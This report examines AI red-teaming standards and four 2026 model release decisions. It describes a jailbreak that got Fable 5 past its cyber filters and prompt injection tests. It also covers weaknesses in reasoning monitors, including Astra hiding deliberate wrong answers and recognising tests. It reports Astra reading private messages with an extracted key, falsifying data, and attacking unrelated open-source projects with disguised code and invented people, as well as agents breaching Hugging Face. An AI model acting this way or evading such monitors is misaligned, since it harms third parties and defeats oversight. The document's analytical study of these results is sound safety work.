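A technical standard is normally voluntary but becomes binding when a law or a contract refers to it. Published standards relevant to AI testing give little guidance on how to run a red team, and most of the documents that would give more are drafts.

| Document | Status | Use for a red team |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but no method of attack |
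| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Published 2020 | General guidance on testing AI-based systems, older than today's chatbots |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Draft | Would cover AI red teaming specifically |
| NIST's outline for a TEVV standard | Draft, 2025 | Would define testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework | Draft, August 2026 | Would help organisations plan evaluations |

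A company can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published by two international bodies. The certificate shows that the company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that anyone has attacked its product, let alone that the product withstood the attack.

The lack of standards also weakens the EU's law. Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists. Until then, two developers can both claim to have done state-of-the-art adversarial testing after doing very different amounts of work. The insurer's contract should therefore specify the testers' access, the 40 hours and the pass mark, rather than only require "red teaming to industry standards".

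## Release decisions of 2026 and the evidence behind them

There is no published standard for how much red teaming a release requires, so its influence is best judged by what developers and governments have done with the results. The four cases examined here, all from 2026, are Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

The reasons for release decisions are easy to confuse. A red team finding is a failure that testers provoked, such as a jailbreak. A capability test measures what a model can do, so a high score may justify caution even though nothing has failed. Developers also react to incidents, competitors, investors and governments.

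### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time the company had published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) without selling the model.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could work autonomously and whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons. The weapons tests used expert red teamers and trials with a virology protocol. But Anthropic decided who could use the model based on the cybersecurity results. Huang, a blogger on AI agents, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model had "saturated" nearly all of its cyber tests, meaning it scored close to the maximum. Such tests can't measure how much further a model's ability goes, so work on real software was more informative. Anthropic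 reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It could also write programs that exploited such flaws with little human steering, according to hugobowne's summary of the card, in *Section 3*.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote up this work, but it counts here as a capability test because the model did what the testers asked. Red teamers also attacked Mythos Preview itself, and it held up well. Kuber, in *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model*, reports from the card that attacks through a web browser worked in 0.68 per cent of test environments, compared with 80.41 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though it was much harder to hijack in these tests than Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

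Anthropic gave access to the model to members of Project Glasswing, organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their software. This appears to have been management's choice rather than a requirement of any published rule, since the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

Kuber wondered whether Anthropic had exaggerated other dangers, but found the cyber section the most substantial part of its case. Outsiders can check individual vulnerabilities once the software's owners have fixed and published them. These checks are better evidence than a benchmark score, but they take time and leave out flaws that are still secret.

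### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5, which had strong filters, to everyone. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both for all users. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days because users got Fable 5 back a day after the controls ended.

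A reported jailbreak led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got past Fable 5's filters, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

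The company then repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak does little harm if it unlocks only what anyone can already get. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the government could reasonably ask whether the method would also work on harder targets that weaker models can't attack. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability to attack such targets, but its account doesn't describe any test on them.

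Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks also doesn't settle whether this jailbreak was minor. Two of its four scores measure how much ability a jailbreak adds and how many tasks it works for, and both would be low on Anthropic's evidence. The other two measure how little effort an attack takes and how easily somebody could discover the method. Both might be high if the method amounts to asking the model to fix some code. Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor therefore depends heavily on its comparison with other models.

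Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when they should act on a jailbreak. The public record doesn't show why officials lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, the government's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards, and the company had promised officials earlier access to future models. Any of these could have persuaded officials. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Defense Department, but the record doesn't show that this influenced the order.

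Fable 5 returned with the stricter filter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Here a red team finding changed who could use a model, but it is much less clear that the finding was serious enough to justify the change.

### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra

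On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to several days of internal tests and to expert assessments. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's tests had the same weakness as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included information about some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead.

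OpenAI therefore built a set of 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on these was at most 31.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Part of the drop from 100 per cent may reflect scoring differences, because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. During the new test, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

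Experts then gave Astra an objective and let it work alone, supervising only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours it had broken into a copy of a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official version. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

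The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest tasks. One definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two systems, a browser and an operating system, do not meet that description. OpenAI still placed Astra at that level. This reading was cautious and sensible, since wrongly rating a model Critical mainly causes delay.

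OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra took no part in that attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the resulting delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason.

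Commercial pressure could have pushed OpenAI either way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, and that Anthropic had just insisted it had no need to slow down. A company in that position wants revenue soon but also wants investors to see it as careful. This evidence doesn't show how much weight OpenAI's leaders gave to either concern.

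### What the release depended on

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it within days. Ordinary users did not get its strongest cyber functions.

OpenAI measured the effect of this restriction. When testers asked the standard version to write programs that prove a vulnerability is exploitable, it completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92 per cent of them, but 3.5 per cent of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests.

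Training and filters restrict what the standard version does, but the model still has the ability. A jailbreak that defeated both could give anyone access to that ability, so much of the case for release depended on tests of the safeguards.

Among those tests, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company added defences against them. This is the clearest red team result in the Astra case, but it did not change the decision to release. Part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules.

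Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack counted only if it made Astra do forbidden tasks without making it much worse at them. The companies could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which makes their failure stronger evidence for the safeguards. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they worked or how many attacks they tried.

On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra without its filters refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had attacking programs write the prompts to defeat earlier models. The 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past the filters.

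In a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in a given scenario was 8.5 per cent, down from 27 per cent for Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of single attacks. The two sets of attacks differ, but Gray Swan's figure is a better guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

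SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, tested a version with safeguards on biology requests. That version refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. Its answers to the requests it should have refused may vary greatly in how dangerous they are.

### Better behaviour that is harder to monitor

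OpenAI also needed to show that Astra would not do damage on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that its agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face, and put a second copy of each solution in nearby systems that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks legitimately.

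OpenAI then replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with both models. A monitoring program flagged seriously unauthorised behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages.

These results are encouraging, but Astra's written reasoning often included a suspicion that it was being tested. This happened in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research found the same suspicion in 41 to 51 per cent of its own samples, depending on how long it let the model think. Apollo had only three days for its testing. In one simulated research task, it caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates are not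 substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

Astra has also become harder to supervise by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on release day, lists this among its main findings. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A program that read the reasoning detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's.

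OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level in biology partly because it scored below the company's thresholds on four difficult tasks. Those low scores are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. There is no evidence that Astra held back on those tasks, but OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably detect a hidden attempt to do so.

OpenAI replies that most of the worrying results come from experiments in which it instructed Astra to deceive, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. The distinction between ability and inclination is fair, but the evidence about inclination comes from tests that Astra often recognises. Researchers know how often it recognises them mainly from reading its reasoning, so they may be underestimating the frequency if Astra writes down less of what matters.

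OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The leaders and the group both relied on an internal report, and outsiders can read only a summary of it.

### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The most troubling outside result came from AISI, the British government's testing institute. AISI gave Astra a mock cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulated the network, so the test could not harm any real system.

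In some runs Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to its task. It wrote malicious code, disguised it as a contribution to a project and invented people to deceive the developers. Sometimes it first made honest contributions to win their trust. AISI designed the test after models did similar things to real projects.

The system card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour occurred in 2 of 500 runs. The true rate with those instructions could still be about 1 in 80, but clear limits evidently made a large difference. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, but in some runs it went ahead after only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automatic.

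On 28 September AISI published higher figures, as The Next Web reported that month. A pre-release version of Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures in the system card can't come from the same runs counted in the same way. Astra did much worse than Sol in this comparison but much better in OpenAI's own test with planted targets, so which model stays within its limits more often may depend on the kind of limit.

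AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with cyberattacks, so the result shows what the underlying model may do when those filters are missing or fail. It is most relevant to OpenAI's own experiments and to vetted customers who work with looser filters.

The 29.2 per cent figure does not show that ordinary customers will see such attacks that often in their conversations, or even in their cybersecurity tasks. The released product has the classifiers and a second program that watches for unauthorised actions. The simulated task was also one in which a model had failed repeatedly and might resort to cheating. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, sometimes because it had noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in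 real use. AISI is doing further experiments on this.

The condition also doesn't prove that the released product is safe. A fair estimate would require running the same scenario with the safeguards on, and neither the system card nor the figures reported in September include that comparison. The monitoring program can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but it runs alongside the model, so the harmful action may already have happened by then. In one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the monitor doesn't run at all because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another, it can sometimes raise an alert but can't pause the work automatically.

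This would matter to the insurer if its supplier offered Astra as a replacement for the model behind the claims assistant. The engineers would need to check which interface they use and whether anything can stop the assistant halfway through a payment. OpenAI reports that, in deliberately difficult office tasks, Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3 per cent of the time when it had instructions on when to ask for approval, compared with 7.4 per cent for Sol. But C1 allows no unauthorised transactions, so the insurer would keep its payment check and hire a team to attack the assistant again.

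### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of the four cases, this seems the most likely to be one where safety testing changed the decision, because the finding concerned the model's own behaviour and OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

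In the reported accounts, however, OpenAI does not say how many runs failed, what the model did or what result would have been good enough. Since the summer the company has required a model to pass alignment tests before employees may use it widely, but it is not public whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed those tests or a later one.

The timing makes the cause harder to isolate. A few days earlier, OpenAI had begun an 11-day halt after a model bypassed its network restrictions. The test results may have been decisive on their own, or the incident may have made OpenAI's managers less willing to accept results they might otherwise have tolerated.

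GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased in early October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since set a new release date or what the model must achieve before release.

### Which findings changed a decision

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | None known to have affected access | Not at issue | Fewer unauthorised actions than Sol in OpenAI's tests, more in AISI's | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
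| Security findings | Much harder to hijack than Opus 4.6 | One method of getting past the cyber filter | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then defended against | None published |
| Risk findings | Could make cyberattacks much easier | Other models could do the same, according to Anthropic | Critical cyber ability | None published |
| What the rule required | No published cyber threshold | No published standard for government action | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Alignment tests, with no published pass mark |
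| Decision | Selected organisations only | Suspended after a government order | Released with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Withheld |
| What outsiders can check | Vulnerabilities, once published | Anthropic's account, but not the government's reasons | Many results, but not the full safeguards report | Almost nothing |
| What happened next | Anthropic released a newer model with filters in June | Returned with a stricter filter | OpenAI corrected its system card, and AISI published higher attack rates | Still unreleased in early October |
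| Main reason | Capability tests | Reported jailbreak and government pressure | Capability tests, after an incident | Alignment tests, possibly influenced by an incident |

The restrictions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were based on capability tests. Red teamers attacked both models, but there is no public evidence that any of those attacks changed who could use them. OpenAI knew about AISI's early results and the decline in monitoring when it launched Astra, and it published both, but there is no public evidence that either affected the launch.

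The findings may still have led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring, though it may have planned the restrictions before anyone wrote a report. It added one public caution on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the system card to explain that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI publishes thresholds for some capabilities but not for its safeguards. In one test of laboratory knowledge, it treats a score of 80 per cent as a sign of High biological ability. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent, which helped place the model at the High level. Readers can follow and dispute that reasoning. OpenAI has also promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline beyond a limit without new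 ways to show that they are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. It also has not said how many simulated attacks AISI would have had to record for OpenAI to postpone the launch.
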